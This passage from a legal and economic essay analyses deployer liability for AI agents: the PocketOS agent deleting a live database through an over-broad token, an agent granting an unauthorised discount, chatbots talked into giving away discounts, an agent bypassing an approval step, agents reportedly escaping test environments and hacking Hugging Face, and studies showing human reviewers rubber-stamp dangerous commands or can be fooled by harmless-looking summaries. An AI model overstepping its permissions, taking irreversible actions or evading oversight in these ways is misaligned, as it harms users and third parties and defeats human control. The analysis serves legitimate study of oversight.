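#### As a commercial agent

The AI agent did not negotiate anything, so the rules on commercial agents would not help the rental firms. The related rules on authority could matter if PocketOS sued Railway for carrying out the deletion. Abdelwahab writes that the request was authenticated and that Railway's system treated it like any other automated request. Railway could argue, by analogy with apparent authority, that PocketOS had created a token that made its holder look authorised.

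PocketOS could reply that it had created the token for web addresses and that Railway's process had given no warning that the token could delete data. If that is true, PocketOS has the better argument, because Railway would have helped cause the misunderstanding it wanted to rely on. To avoid the dispute, PocketOS would have needed to find out exactly what each token allowed and keep broad tokens out of the AI agent's reach.

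#### As a mandatary

Under § 665 of the German Civil Code, a mandatary would have had to ask before going beyond the task, unless waiting was dangerous. That exception would not have applied, because a fault in a test system could have waited until Monday. If PocketOS's contract with the vendor contained a term modelled on the Swiss rule, PocketOS could pass the loss on to the vendor, but it would have to compensate the rental firms first.

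PocketOS would have had to limit the task to the test system, list deletion among the acts that need special approval, and name someone to answer questions. A French court would probably not call software maintenance a mandate, but the same precautions would still make sense.

#### As a helper

The helper rule gives the rental firms their easiest claim. Railway is a company, so if it was at fault, a court could hold PocketOS liable under § 278 of the German Civil Code without deciding whether software can be a helper. If the AI agent alone had made a mistake, the firms would have to rely on Hacker's analogy or the broader one Lohmann and Preßler defend. PocketOS might object that the AI agent was working on a test copy and not performing the service, but this seems weak because maintaining the software is part of what the rental firms pay for.

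No precaution would have excused PocketOS under § 278, although a separate backup would have reduced the damages. Under Swiss law, PocketOS could also have used the subscription contract to limit its liability for helpers.

### A discount the AI agent could not give

The second incident is hypothetical. A furniture manufacturer lets its AI agent give trade customers up to 10% off. A hotel places an order with a list price of €50,000, and the AI agent grants it 40% off. The hotel expects to pay €30,000, but the lowest price the AI agent had authority to accept was €45,000, so €15,000 is in dispute.

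The AI agent had no actual authority to offer the discount, so the manufacturer has to honour it only if the hotel could reasonably believe that the AI agent had authority. (A court that regards the AI agent as a tool would ask instead whether the hotel knew, or should have known, that the offer was a mistake.) The hotel has a strong case if the manufacturer presents the AI agent as its sales department and has honoured discounts of 35% before, and a weak one if the hotel saw a notice that staff must confirm any discount above 10%. Between those extremes, the court would look at what is normal in the trade, since a 40% discount is easier to believe on last year's chairs than on a made-to-measure reception desk.

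How the customer got the discount also matters. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a British case in which the customer reportedly spent an hour persuading a chatbot to raise its discount to 80%, on an order worth more than £8,000. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) considers it unreasonable to believe that a chatbot manipulated into selling a Chevy Tahoe for $1 was still authorised to sell cars. A customer who simply accepts a plausible offer is in a better position. Hughes's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (2026) describes a car dealer who withdrew a chatbot's offer because it was too good. US courts had not yet ruled definitively on such questions, according to Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* (2026).

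If the manufacturer is not bound, the hotel does not automatically owe €45,000 and can usually withdraw from the deal. But if the hotel had turned down a rival's offer of €38,000, which has since expired, and now has to pay €45,000, it has lost €7,000 by relying on the AI agent. It might recover that sum if the manufacturer was responsible for a careless statement.

#### How quickly must the manufacturer object?

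As with the chatbot's discount code, a quick objection helps only if the AI agent lacked apparent authority.

If the manufacturer was not bound, its deadline for ratifying the deal under German law depends on the agent's category. Under the general rule, § 177 of the Civil Code, the hotel can ask the manufacturer whether it accepts the deal. The manufacturer then has two weeks to ratify it, and silence counts as a refusal.

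Silence has the opposite effect under § 91a of the Commercial Code, which covers commercial agents. If the hotel did not know that the agent lacked authority, the deal counts as ratified unless the manufacturer rejects it without undue delay after learning of it and its main terms from the agent or the hotel. A similar rule covers employees who sell away from the company's premises. If the manufacturer ignores the hotel's email, it could therefore have no contract under the general rule but have to deliver for €30,000 under the rule on commercial agents.

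If a court applied § 91a to an AI agent by analogy, the manufacturer's time to reject the sale might start to run when the software sent its order report, even if no employee read it for three days. The manufacturer should therefore have its order system hold any sale with a discount above 10% and alert an employee, who should contact the hotel the same day.

In France, article 1158 of the Civil Code lets a customer who doubts a representative's authority write to the principal before signing and ask for confirmation by a reasonable deadline. If the letter says that silence will count as confirmation, the representative is treated as authorised when the principal doesn't reply in time. A manufacturer whose AI agent also answers its post would need to make sure that such letters reach a person. US law sets no fixed deadline, but a manufacturer that knows about the discount and ships the furniture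 with an invoice for €30,000 will usually have ratified the discount.

The date of the discount also matters. If the hotel had already ordered at €45,000 on Monday and the AI agent cut the price on Tuesday, the German rule that commercial agents cannot normally change existing contracts would help the manufacturer.

The rule on helpers, § 278, would not make the manufacturer sell for €30,000, because it concerns the performance of duties, not the power to make contracts. But the manufacturer already owes the hotel some care while they negotiate, as the shop did in the linoleum case. If a court treated the AI agent as a helper, the hotel could claim its €7,000 but not the full €15,000 difference in price.

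### Monitoring, instruction and correction compared

The table shows what a deployer would do if it applied each category to its AI agent or, for the contractor category, to the vendor. Some entries are legal duties towards people that also make sense for software, and others are precautions that would help the deployer defend a claim.

| | Employee | Independent contractor | Commercial agent | Mandatary | Helper rule |
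|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Keep logs, check samples of the work, and approve irreversible steps in advance | Check the vendor's record before signing and renewing; watch the work where the deployer controls it or has a non-delegable duty | The EU Directive requires none, but compare deals with the AI agent's authority | Read its reports, compare its accounts with invoices, and have someone available for questions | Test regularly and keep dated results for claims by outsiders; monitoring does not excuse a breach of contract |
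| Instruction | Set limits, say when to involve a person, and enforce the limits technically | Describe the job and its dangers to the vendor; take care with any instructions the deployer writes itself | Keep prices and product data current, and tell customers the limits | Define the task, list the acts that need approval, and answer requests for directions | Give suitable instructions and keep a record of which were in force when |
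| Correction | Restrict or withdraw every copy after a known failure, and retest before restoring it | Set the vendor a deadline for repairs, and replace the vendor if failures continue | Reject unauthorised deals at once; tell customers when authority ends | Cancel its credentials, tell third parties, and reserve any claim against the vendor | Fix known errors and record the repair; compensate customers when the work falls short |

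For PocketOS, the same three precautions would have addressed most of the entries in the table: a token that worked only on the test system, a backup with another provider, and a person's approval before any deletion. The furniture manufacturer would have needed an order system that rejected discounts above 10%. Both companies could have taken these precautions without first choosing a category.

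### When the choice changes who pays

The categories matter more when the victim is a stranger. Suppose the token in the unrelated file had belonged to a freelance designer who had no contract with PocketOS, and the AI agent had deleted the designer's files. Assume the law lets the designer claim for lost files, and that a court applies each category's rules to the AI agent by analogy, without any special exception.

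| Category | PocketOS can prove that it was careful | Nobody can prove whether it was careful | The designer can prove that it was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee (US rule) | PocketOS pays | PocketOS pays | PocketOS pays |
| Independent contractor, commercial agent or mandatary | PocketOS does not pay | PocketOS does not pay | PocketOS pays |
| Helper (German § 831) | PocketOS does not pay | PocketOS pays | PocketOS pays |

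Where PocketOS does not pay, the designer would need a claim against Anthropic, Railway or the maker of Cursor, and would have to show that one of them was careless or had supplied a defective product.

The middle column is likely to matter most in practice because PocketOS would hold most of the records. Missing records would protect PocketOS if a court treated the AI agent like a contractor, but would make PocketOS lose the case if the court applied § 831.

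## Which category gives deployers a reason to supervise?

A business has little reason to keep records if it expects their absence to protect it in court. Rules about who pays for an accident therefore affect how businesses act beforehand. Oversight takes staff time and software, and it slows work down. A business that considers only its own costs will pay for oversight if doing so reduces its expected claims by more than the oversight costs.

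### A worked example

Suppose an unmonitored AI agent has a 5% chance of causing an outsider €1,000,000 of harm this year, and monitoring it would cost €20,000 and reduce that chance to 1%. Without monitoring, the expected harm is €50,000. With monitoring, it falls to €10,000, which brings the total cost to €30,000 once the monitoring is included. Monitoring is therefore worth paying for if everyone's costs are counted together.

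How much the deployer pays when its AI agent causes harm depends on the liability rule. The table assumes that the deployer can pay any claim, that victims always sue and can prove what happened, and that a human worker who caused the same harm would have been at fault.

| Rule | Deployer's expected cost without monitoring | Deployer's expected cost with monitoring | Cheaper choice for the deployer | Expected loss left with victims |
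|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, like an employer's | €50,000 | €30,000 | Monitor | €0 |
| Liability for fault, where courts expect monitoring | €50,000 | €20,000 | Monitor | €10,000 |
| Liability only if the deployer controls the work | €0 | €30,000 | Stay hands-off | €50,000 |

Under strict liability, the deployer bears the whole cost whether or not it monitors, so it chooses the cheaper option. A fault rule gives it a stronger incentive to monitor. Monitoring then saves it €30,000 instead of €20,000, because a deployer that has monitored properly owes nothing for the accidents that still happen.

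Those remaining accidents cost victims an average of €10,000 a year, which the deployer has no reason to count under the fault rule when it decides whether to use the AI agent. Suppose the agent would earn the deployer €25,000 a year before monitoring and accident costs. Under the fault rule, the deployer would spend €20,000 on monitoring, keep €5,000 and use the agent. But monitoring and accidents together cost €30,000, so the deployer and victims together would be €5,000 worse off. Under strict liability, the deployer would bear that loss itself, so it would not use the agent. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998), a survey of the economic literature, treats this as a general weakness of fault rules, which can make businesses careful but let them do too much of a risky activity.

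The last row of the table overstates the law on independent contractors. A client is still liable for choosing a contractor carelessly, and a right to control the work can make the client an employer even if the client never uses it. A deployer therefore cannot escape liability just by ignoring its logs. It would have to give up the power to change the AI agent's instructions, for example by buying a service whose settings only the vendor can alter. That could be worse than ignoring the logs, because the deployer's staff could not correct a mistake even if they noticed it.

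### Contractors who cannot pay

In *Beyond Master-Servant* (2005), a critique of vicarious liability, the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen and the economist Bentley MacLeod argue that holding organisations liable for employees but not for contractors discourages them from taking direct control, even where direct control is the best way to prevent accidents. Organisations also have too little reason to make their contractors careful by other means, such as the terms of payment. Worse, they gain by hiring contractors who are "judgment-proof", meaning they cannot afford to pay a court's award.

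The worked example shows how large that last advantage can be. Suppose the deployer hands the whole job to a vendor and is not liable for the vendor's mistakes. A vendor that can pay €1,000,000 will monitor the AI agent, and it must charge at least €30,000 to cover the monitoring and the remaining risk. A vendor with only €50,000 in assets cannot lose more than that. Its expected liability is €2,500 without monitoring and €500 with it, so it will not spend €20,000 on monitoring to save €2,000. It can undercut the careful vendor by €27,500 a year, while the risk of a €1,000,000 accident stays at 5%.

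Kolt raises the same concern about applying agency law naively to AI agents, and quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate." Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who can afford to compensate for it. In the example, that would favor holding the deployer or the careful vendor liable, rather than the vendor with €50,000.

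Large companies do not always choose such contractors, even when their liability rises. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled its cargo in Alaska in 1989, US law made companies liable for much more of the cost of oil spills. Using a model of the companies' choice and evidence from the US oil industry between 1982 and 1996, Brooks (2002) found in *Liability and Organizational Choice* that the major oil companies carried more crude oil in US waters themselves than before the accident, both in absolute terms and as a share of the total. Academics and industry observers had predicted that the majors would pass their shipping to small firms that could not pay for spills.

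One explanation is that a contractor with little to lose takes little care, and the extra accidents can cost the client more than it saves. But there are signs that strict liability led some US businesses that handle toxic substances to move risky production into smaller firms. For an AI agent's deployer, a vendor with little to lose is a poor bargain if the vendor's mistakes lose the deployer customers or expose it to claims for breach of contract, but a better one if they harm only strangers.

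### When should the employer pay?

If both employer and worker can pay, and can easily agree on who bears the risk, it makes little difference whom the law holds liable, because they will shift the cost between them by contract. Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, therefore examines what happens when such agreements are expensive or the worker has too little money. The result depends partly on how much the worker could pay, how well the employer can see whether the worker is careful, how long the two will work together, and whether the victim already had dealings with the business.

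In the later article on the scope of employment, Sykes explains that the worker's lack of money causes three problems if the worker alone is liable. The worker takes too little care, because the most the worker can lose is less than the harm. The business grows too large, because its prices leave out part of the harm it causes. And the employer has a reason not to take over the risk.

Sykes illustrates the third problem with a worker who has $10,000 and faces a 10% chance of a $1 million judgment. To protect the worker's $10,000, the employer would have to promise to pay the full judgment, at an expected cost of $100,000. That is probably more than the worker's wage, so the employer leaves the risk with the worker. It may even look for workers with no money to do its most dangerous jobs, and vicarious liability removes the advantage of hiring them.

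The victim's earlier dealings with the business matter because customers can sometimes protect themselves. If a hotel's guests knew how often its staff lost luggage, they would pay less for a room, and the hotel would bear the cost of careless staff even without a lawsuit. Guests seldom know this, and a passer-by pays the hotel nothing. Liability rules therefore matter most to strangers, whom the contractor, commercial agent and mandatary models protect least.

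#### A worker with no assets and no fear

An AI agent is an extreme case of a worker who cannot pay, which strengthens the case for making the deployer pay.

One of the usual objections to holding principals liable also does not apply to AI agents. Workers may become less careful when their employer pays for their mistakes, especially if the employer cannot see what they are doing. Kraakman's survey reports that liability for principals who cannot monitor may even make accidents more likely for this reason. The threat of being sued does not make an AI agent careful, so shifting liability to its deployer cannot make it less careful.

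According to Kolt, pay and penalties also address the wrong problem. They deal with people who could do the job properly but would rather not, whereas an AI agent more often fails because it cannot handle an unfamiliar task. Programming it to value its own money would make matters worse by giving it interests that could conflict with its user's. A deployer facing liability should therefore spend money on tests, limits and better software rather than on imitating a bonus scheme.

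The vendor, however, has assets and responds to costs. If the law makes only the deployer liable, the vendor may take too little care unless the deployer can recover some of the loss from the vendor. A small deployer may have less money than its vendor and much less ability to improve the software. Kraakman notes that, outside the usual case of a large firm and its employees, nobody should simply presume that the principal is richer than the agent or can see how careful the agent is.

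A deployer can be judgment-proof too. In the worked example, monitoring reduces the chance of an accident by four percentage points. A deployer with €300,000 in assets can lose only that much, so monitoring lowers its expected payments by just €12,000, less than the €20,000 that monitoring costs. Strict liability gives a deployer reason to monitor only if it has more than €500,000 to lose. The law could require smaller deployers to insure, which would help most if insurers charged less to businesses that monitored.

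#### Logs that help the other side

So far the example has assumed that victims can always prove their case, but much of the evidence comes from monitoring. Suppose a victim can prove what happened in every case if the deployer keeps logs, but in only 30% of cases if it does not. Without monitoring, the deployer's expected liability falls from €50,000 to €15,000. With monitoring, it still pays €30,000 in total, so even under a strict rule it is now cheaper not to monitor.

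Kraakman credits Arlen's 1994 work on corporate crime with identifying this problem, and explains that it also affects civil claims for wrongs that are hard to detect. Under the ordinary rule for employers, a business with evidence of its employee's negligence has a strong reason to withhold it. Strict liability for the harm itself would reduce that incentive but not remove it, because records can still connect the business to the accident.

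A court can counter this by holding missing records against the deployer. Under a rule like § 831 of the German Civil Code, which makes a business prove that it supervised its helper, a deployer without records would again face an expected bill of €50,000. Imputing the AI agent's knowledge to the deployer would also help, since the deployer could not gain by leaving the agent's messages unread.

Kraakman also discusses mixed rules, which combine strict liability with a separate duty to monitor. A mixed rule could triple the damages for a deployer that kept no logs. The expected cost of not monitoring would then be €45,000 (30% of €50,000, times three), which is more than the €30,000 that a careful deployer pays. Unlike under a plain fault rule, the deployer would still pay for accidents that monitoring does not prevent.

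Another possibility is a privilege that stops claimants from using the results of a company's own checks against it. Some US environmental rules protect internal audits this way. A privilege makes it safer for a business to look for problems, but victims lose evidence, as the applicants in *Workday* did when the court let the company keep its bias tests confidential.

### Can anyone monitor an AI agent well?

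All these figures depend on monitoring reducing the chance of harm from 5% to 1%. Kolt doubts that conventional monitoring can do so. AI agents may work faster than staff can read, and a single system can deal with a huge number of people at once. Some of their tasks, such as running an online shop, involve decisions that are hard to judge at the time. They may also do something that a reviewer would not know to look for.

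Relying on people to check AI agents defeats part of the purpose, because businesses buy them to do things faster or better than people. A second AI agent could monitor the first, but it might have similar faults, and staff might trust the pair too much. Monitoring also only finds problems, so someone or something still has to stop them.

Desai and Riedl rely on technical limits instead. To affect anything outside its own system, an AI agent normally has to send a request through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests between programs. The receiving program can reject the agent's request.

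In one hypothetical, a historian named Marla asks an AI agent to buy books on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. Two sellers' pricing programs have pushed the price of one rare book to $24 million. The AI agent tries to buy it, but the credit card company rejects the payment because it exceeds Marla's limit. For smaller purchases, she can set up an alert for anything above $250 and dispute a charge afterwards. Shops may also stop accepting orders from a vendor's AI agents if those agents cause many disputed charges.

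The example shows why Desai and Riedl prefer such controls to legal discipline. An employee with the company's chequebook can overspend, and the company can only dismiss or sue them later, whereas a rejected payment never leaves the account. In the burst pipe case, too, a thermostat that could not be set below 8°C during a frost would have protected the building whatever the AI agent decided.

But someone has to build the limit. At PocketOS, the AI agent also acted through an API, and the hosting company's system deleted the data because the token was valid. Card companies have strong limits partly because their own money is at risk. A website that publishes an AI agent's false accusation against a stranger has no such limit, and the deployer may have little reason to pay for one unless the law makes it liable.

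Riedl and Desai, who make this argument, also write in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that computer science has paid too little attention to loyalty and to third parties who deal with an AI agent. Marla's card limit, for example, protects her and her bank but not a seller whom her agent misleads in a purchase within the limit.

Kolt's position is closer to Desai and Riedl's than their exchange suggests. Kolt also wants automatic logs and points out that software can record its actions in more detail than people record theirs. Kolt's disagreement with Desai and Riedl matters most for harm that nobody can define in advance. A business can set a maximum payment, list permitted recipients or ban deletion, but it is much harder to specify when an email to a customer is misleading. Kolt's doubts about monitoring still apply in such cases.

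### How often people check

Businesses rely heavily on human reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI agent systems in use across 26 fields. In that study, 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how customers used the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of nearly one million tool calls, which are single requests to use a tool, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. An AI model made these classifications, and the company could not see whether a customer's staff checked the work later.

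Anthropic had a fuller view of Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and many managers treat a clerk they have come to trust the same way. Still, the interruption rate does not show whether users stop the actions that would do damage. Their most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction.

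Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their AI agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking at it closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than others. The sample was not representative, and developers who know about problems may simply be those who use agents more. Still, the result gives deployers reason to doubt that a training course would solve the problem.

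### How well they catch mistakes

Anthropic ran the largest direct test of human approval, published in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the software replaced one ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, though the command never ran. The testers stopped it in 143 cases (13.6%). An automated check stopped the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

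The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. In everyday use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high rate alone does not prove carelessness, but together with the experiment it suggests that many people approve by habit.

The testers in the experiment worked in an artificial environment and had no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a company's staff. Anthropic also sells the automated check and used the results to explain why it was making the check the default. The difference is large enough that neither point is likely to explain all of it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that constant requests wear people out but points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.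 He worries more about attackers who use prompt injection.

Requests for approval fail partly because there are so many of them, but people also miss mistakes when they have time to look. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes made a hidden mistake. The study recorded where participants looked and what they did. Participants who missed the hidden mistakes were often very confident. They ran general checks that could not reveal the fault, and some saw evidence of it but misunderstood it.

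*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to tire reviewers with requests, or to show them a harmless summary of a harmful action. A person who approves payments from summaries that the AI agent wrote is easy to deceive with the second kind of attack.

Most of this evidence comes from programming. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for consisting largely of theory and of controlled studies with mostly artificial tasks. An insurance clerk who checks an AI agent's decisions may do better than a tester who checks computer commands, because the clerk knows the policies. But the clerk may also do worse, because a wrong refusal looks much like a right one.

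### Better uses of a reviewer's time

People seem to review plans more critically than single steps. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of requests for permission. A user may reject a harmless plan just because they wanted something else, but that is also a useful part of supervision. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) explains that people not only find errors but also contribute knowledge of the situation and can respond when the requirements change.

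A deployer should therefore have an employee approve the plan and the few steps that could do serious harm, and let software check the rest. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted similar safeguards. When the researchers asked what would persuade them to give AI agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were about limiting the agents' actions or making them easy to see or reverse.

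Some AI agents also need more review than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's. A business with 10,000 tasks a month would have to do 960 more reviews each month with the first system. A deployer that compared the two on accuracy and price alone could easily buy the one that needs more review.

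### What should count as supervision?

Poor monitoring changes the worked example completely. If reviewers catch 13.6% of the accidents that would otherwise happen, they reduce the expected harm by only €6,800, and spending €20,000 on them is a waste. A check that caught 89% would reduce it by €44,500. (Real accidents are more varied than the planted commands, so neither rate would carry over exactly.)

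Under strict liability, the deployer has a financial reason to find out whether its reviewers prevent harm. It pays for any harm that remains, so it gains nothing from reviewers who approve everything, and it will replace them if an automated check works better. Under a fault rule, the deployer's incentive depends on what the court accepts as reasonable care. If the court accepts an employee's approval of every action, the deployer can spend €20,000 on approvals and avoid liability, while victims bear an expected loss of €43,200. The rule would then encourage supervision that prevents little harm.

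Courts could avoid this by asking for evidence that the supervision worked. A deployer can test its reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a harmless imitation of a dangerous request. These tests would also solve a problem that Sykes identified with human workers, which is that an employer can enforce a standard of care only if it can see whether the worker meets it. If staff approve eighteen of twenty planted requests, the company knows it must change the procedure. A victim's lawyer could use the same figure to show that the company was careless, so a court that wants companies to run these tests must also hold a failure to test against them.

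## Have courts, regulators and legislatures chosen a category?

The main official statements on AI agents in the US, England, Singapore and the EU do not class them as employees, independent contractors, commercial agents or mandataries. Most treat the software as a tool for which a company should be responsible, but they differ on whether that company is the developer or the deployer. *Mobley v. Workday* comes closest to using an agency category, but the agent in that case is the vendor, not its software.

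### California's ban on blaming the software

Since January 1, 2026, a company sued in California over harm involving AI cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule comes from the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, and applies to companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it.

An earlier version of the bill contained only the ban. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, records that the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text, now the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, lets defendants raise every other defence and offer evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

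In the burst-pipe case, the property manager could not argue as a defence in a California court that the AI agent had turned off the heating by itself. The manager could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the failure, or that the vendor had caused it by changing the model without notice. The Senate committee confirmed that claimants must prove every element of their case, so the shopkeeper would still have to show that the manager had been careless. The committee knew of no defendant who had used the banned defence successfully, and it cited Air Canada's failed defence of its chatbot as an example of an attempt.

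AB 316 therefore removes a defense without giving victims a new claim. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) justifies this with the tool view, calling AI systems "tools used by human beings". TechNet had warned that the bill risked imposing strict liability, and the committee replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability.

The Assembly committee also wondered whether the owners of "rogue AI" would argue that it had acted outside the scope of its duties, as employers sometimes argue about their staff. The final text of AB 316 does not mention that argument. If a court extended an employer's liability to AI agents by analogy, a deployer might argue that its agent had gone on a frolic, outside the scope of its duties. AB 316 would probably bar that argument, because it is much the same as arguing that the agent acted autonomously. The deployer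 would have a stronger argument that it could not have foreseen this type of harm. Courts will have to separate the two arguments, which may be difficult when the harm was unforeseeable because the software chose its own course.

### Federal enforcement and the bills in Congress

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also views AI agents as tools. At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, he objected to language that makes AI agents sound like people, because companies could use it to avoid liability for results they caused. He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. In *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan calls this the administration's clearest message yet on liability for autonomous agents.

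Ferguson's argument works well when software follows its instructions, but less well for an AI agent like the one in Singapore, which bypassed an approval step without being told to.

Zweifel-Keegan also expects companies to need tamper-proof logs showing who authorised a task, which permissions the AI agent had and what limits applied. This is a commentator's forecast, not a rule the FTC has adopted. The FTC enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. If a shop's AI agent kept promising refunds that the shop never paid, the FTC could act under that section without deciding what kind of agent the software was.

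Within days of Ferguson's remarks, news reports confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates the safety of AI models. The inquiry reportedly concerns their controls on AI agents, their handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. In one incident, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The FTC is not investigating any of the three as an ordinary deployer, so the inquiry may reveal little about how closely a shop or a bank must supervise its software.

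The 2026 inquiry is also a change of direction for Ferguson. In 2024 he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews, because he did not want to penalise a developer for what its customers might do. The FTC cancelled that order in 2025, under his leadership. His position on Rytr would put responsibility mainly on the business that uses a tool, whereas the inquiry concerns companies that build or test one.

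The White House also prefers existing law to new rules, but has talked mostly about developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. On October 9, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm.

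Legal experts doubt that existing law is enough. Suppose a deployer asks its AI agent to find out what competitors charge, and the agent breaks into a competitor's system to get an unpublished price list. A person who did that would probably have committed a crime. But the main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and nobody at the deployer or the developer may have intended a break-in. Law professor Gabriel Weil warns that in cases like this "no one could be liable under current law". The competitor might still have a negligence claim, subject to the usual limits on recovering purely financial losses.

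Two proposals in Congress in October 2026 would make developers liable. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a fault rule, under which developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft proposed strict liability, under which developers would be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Strict liability would give developers a reason to invest in safety beyond what a court would call reasonable. As Stanciuc describes them, neither proposal is meant to make deployers supervise better. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

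Baker McKenzie summarises guidance for deployers from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners. The guidance recommends human oversight, logs, clear accountability and "least-privilege access", which means that an AI agent can reach only what its task requires. PocketOS's agent did not have least-privilege access, because it could reach a token that could delete the live database.

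### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

It is unclear who is visiting a website when an AI agent logs in for a customer. This question matters to Amazon, which sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser agent that shops for its users. According to Baker McKenzie, the complaint alleged that the agent entered password-protected areas through customers' accounts and disguised its activity as ordinary human browsing.

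A federal district court ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agent off Amazon while the case continued. The court thought Amazon was likely to win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law. It rejected, at least for now, the argument that an AI agent automatically has its user's permission to be on a site. On that view, Amazon could treat the software as an intruder even if a customer had let it use her account.

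The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4, 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that the court thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" Amazon's servers in violation of hacking laws. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent. The court also thought the ban would "impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

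Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The appeals court's reasoning resembles DeMott's view of software as an instrument. When someone opens a shop's website in a browser, the visitor is that person, not the company that made the browser. If the same is true of an AI agent, the user is the one who needs permission, so it hardly matters whether the agent inherits it.

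The ruling could both help and hurt deployers. If the café chain's purchasing agent logs in to a supplier's website, the chain would count as the visitor, so the supplier would have a weaker hacking claim against the vendor. But if the agent did something the website's terms forbid, the supplier could argue that the chain itself had broken them. Rijo concludes that no statute now lets retailers bar such agents. This goes further than the ruling, which concerned a temporary order under hacking laws and did not settle whether users must pay for everything their agents buy.

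### The English legal statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, on July 7, 2026. It covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement is not law, but the Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, chairs it. English courts have followed the taskforce's earlier conclusions on cryptocurrency, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

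The statement rejects the employee category for the software itself, because AI is not a person whose wrongs a business could answer for vicariously.

#### Duties that a deployer cannot pass on

The final version of the statement adds a discussion of non-delegable duties (Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) lists the changes). In its example, an NHS trust, which runs public hospitals, buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that this is because diagnosis is integral to the care the trust has taken responsibility for providing.

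A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that the trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The trust would then have to ask the developer for a contribution. Employers have a similar duty to give their staff a safe system of work. If a warehouse's AI agent sent two forklifts into the same aisle and they injured a worker, the warehouse could not defend itself by blaming the vendor.

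This gives patients and employees much of the protection that vicarious liability would give them. But Bishop and Richards-Gaskin point out that such duties are rare, and that under *Woodland*, the swimming-lesson case, the contractor must have been negligent. The statement's example refers to a defect in the tool. If the tool missed a tumour even though the hospital and the developer had both been careful, a court would have to decide whether the defect alone was enough for liability.

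#### Care, records and autonomy

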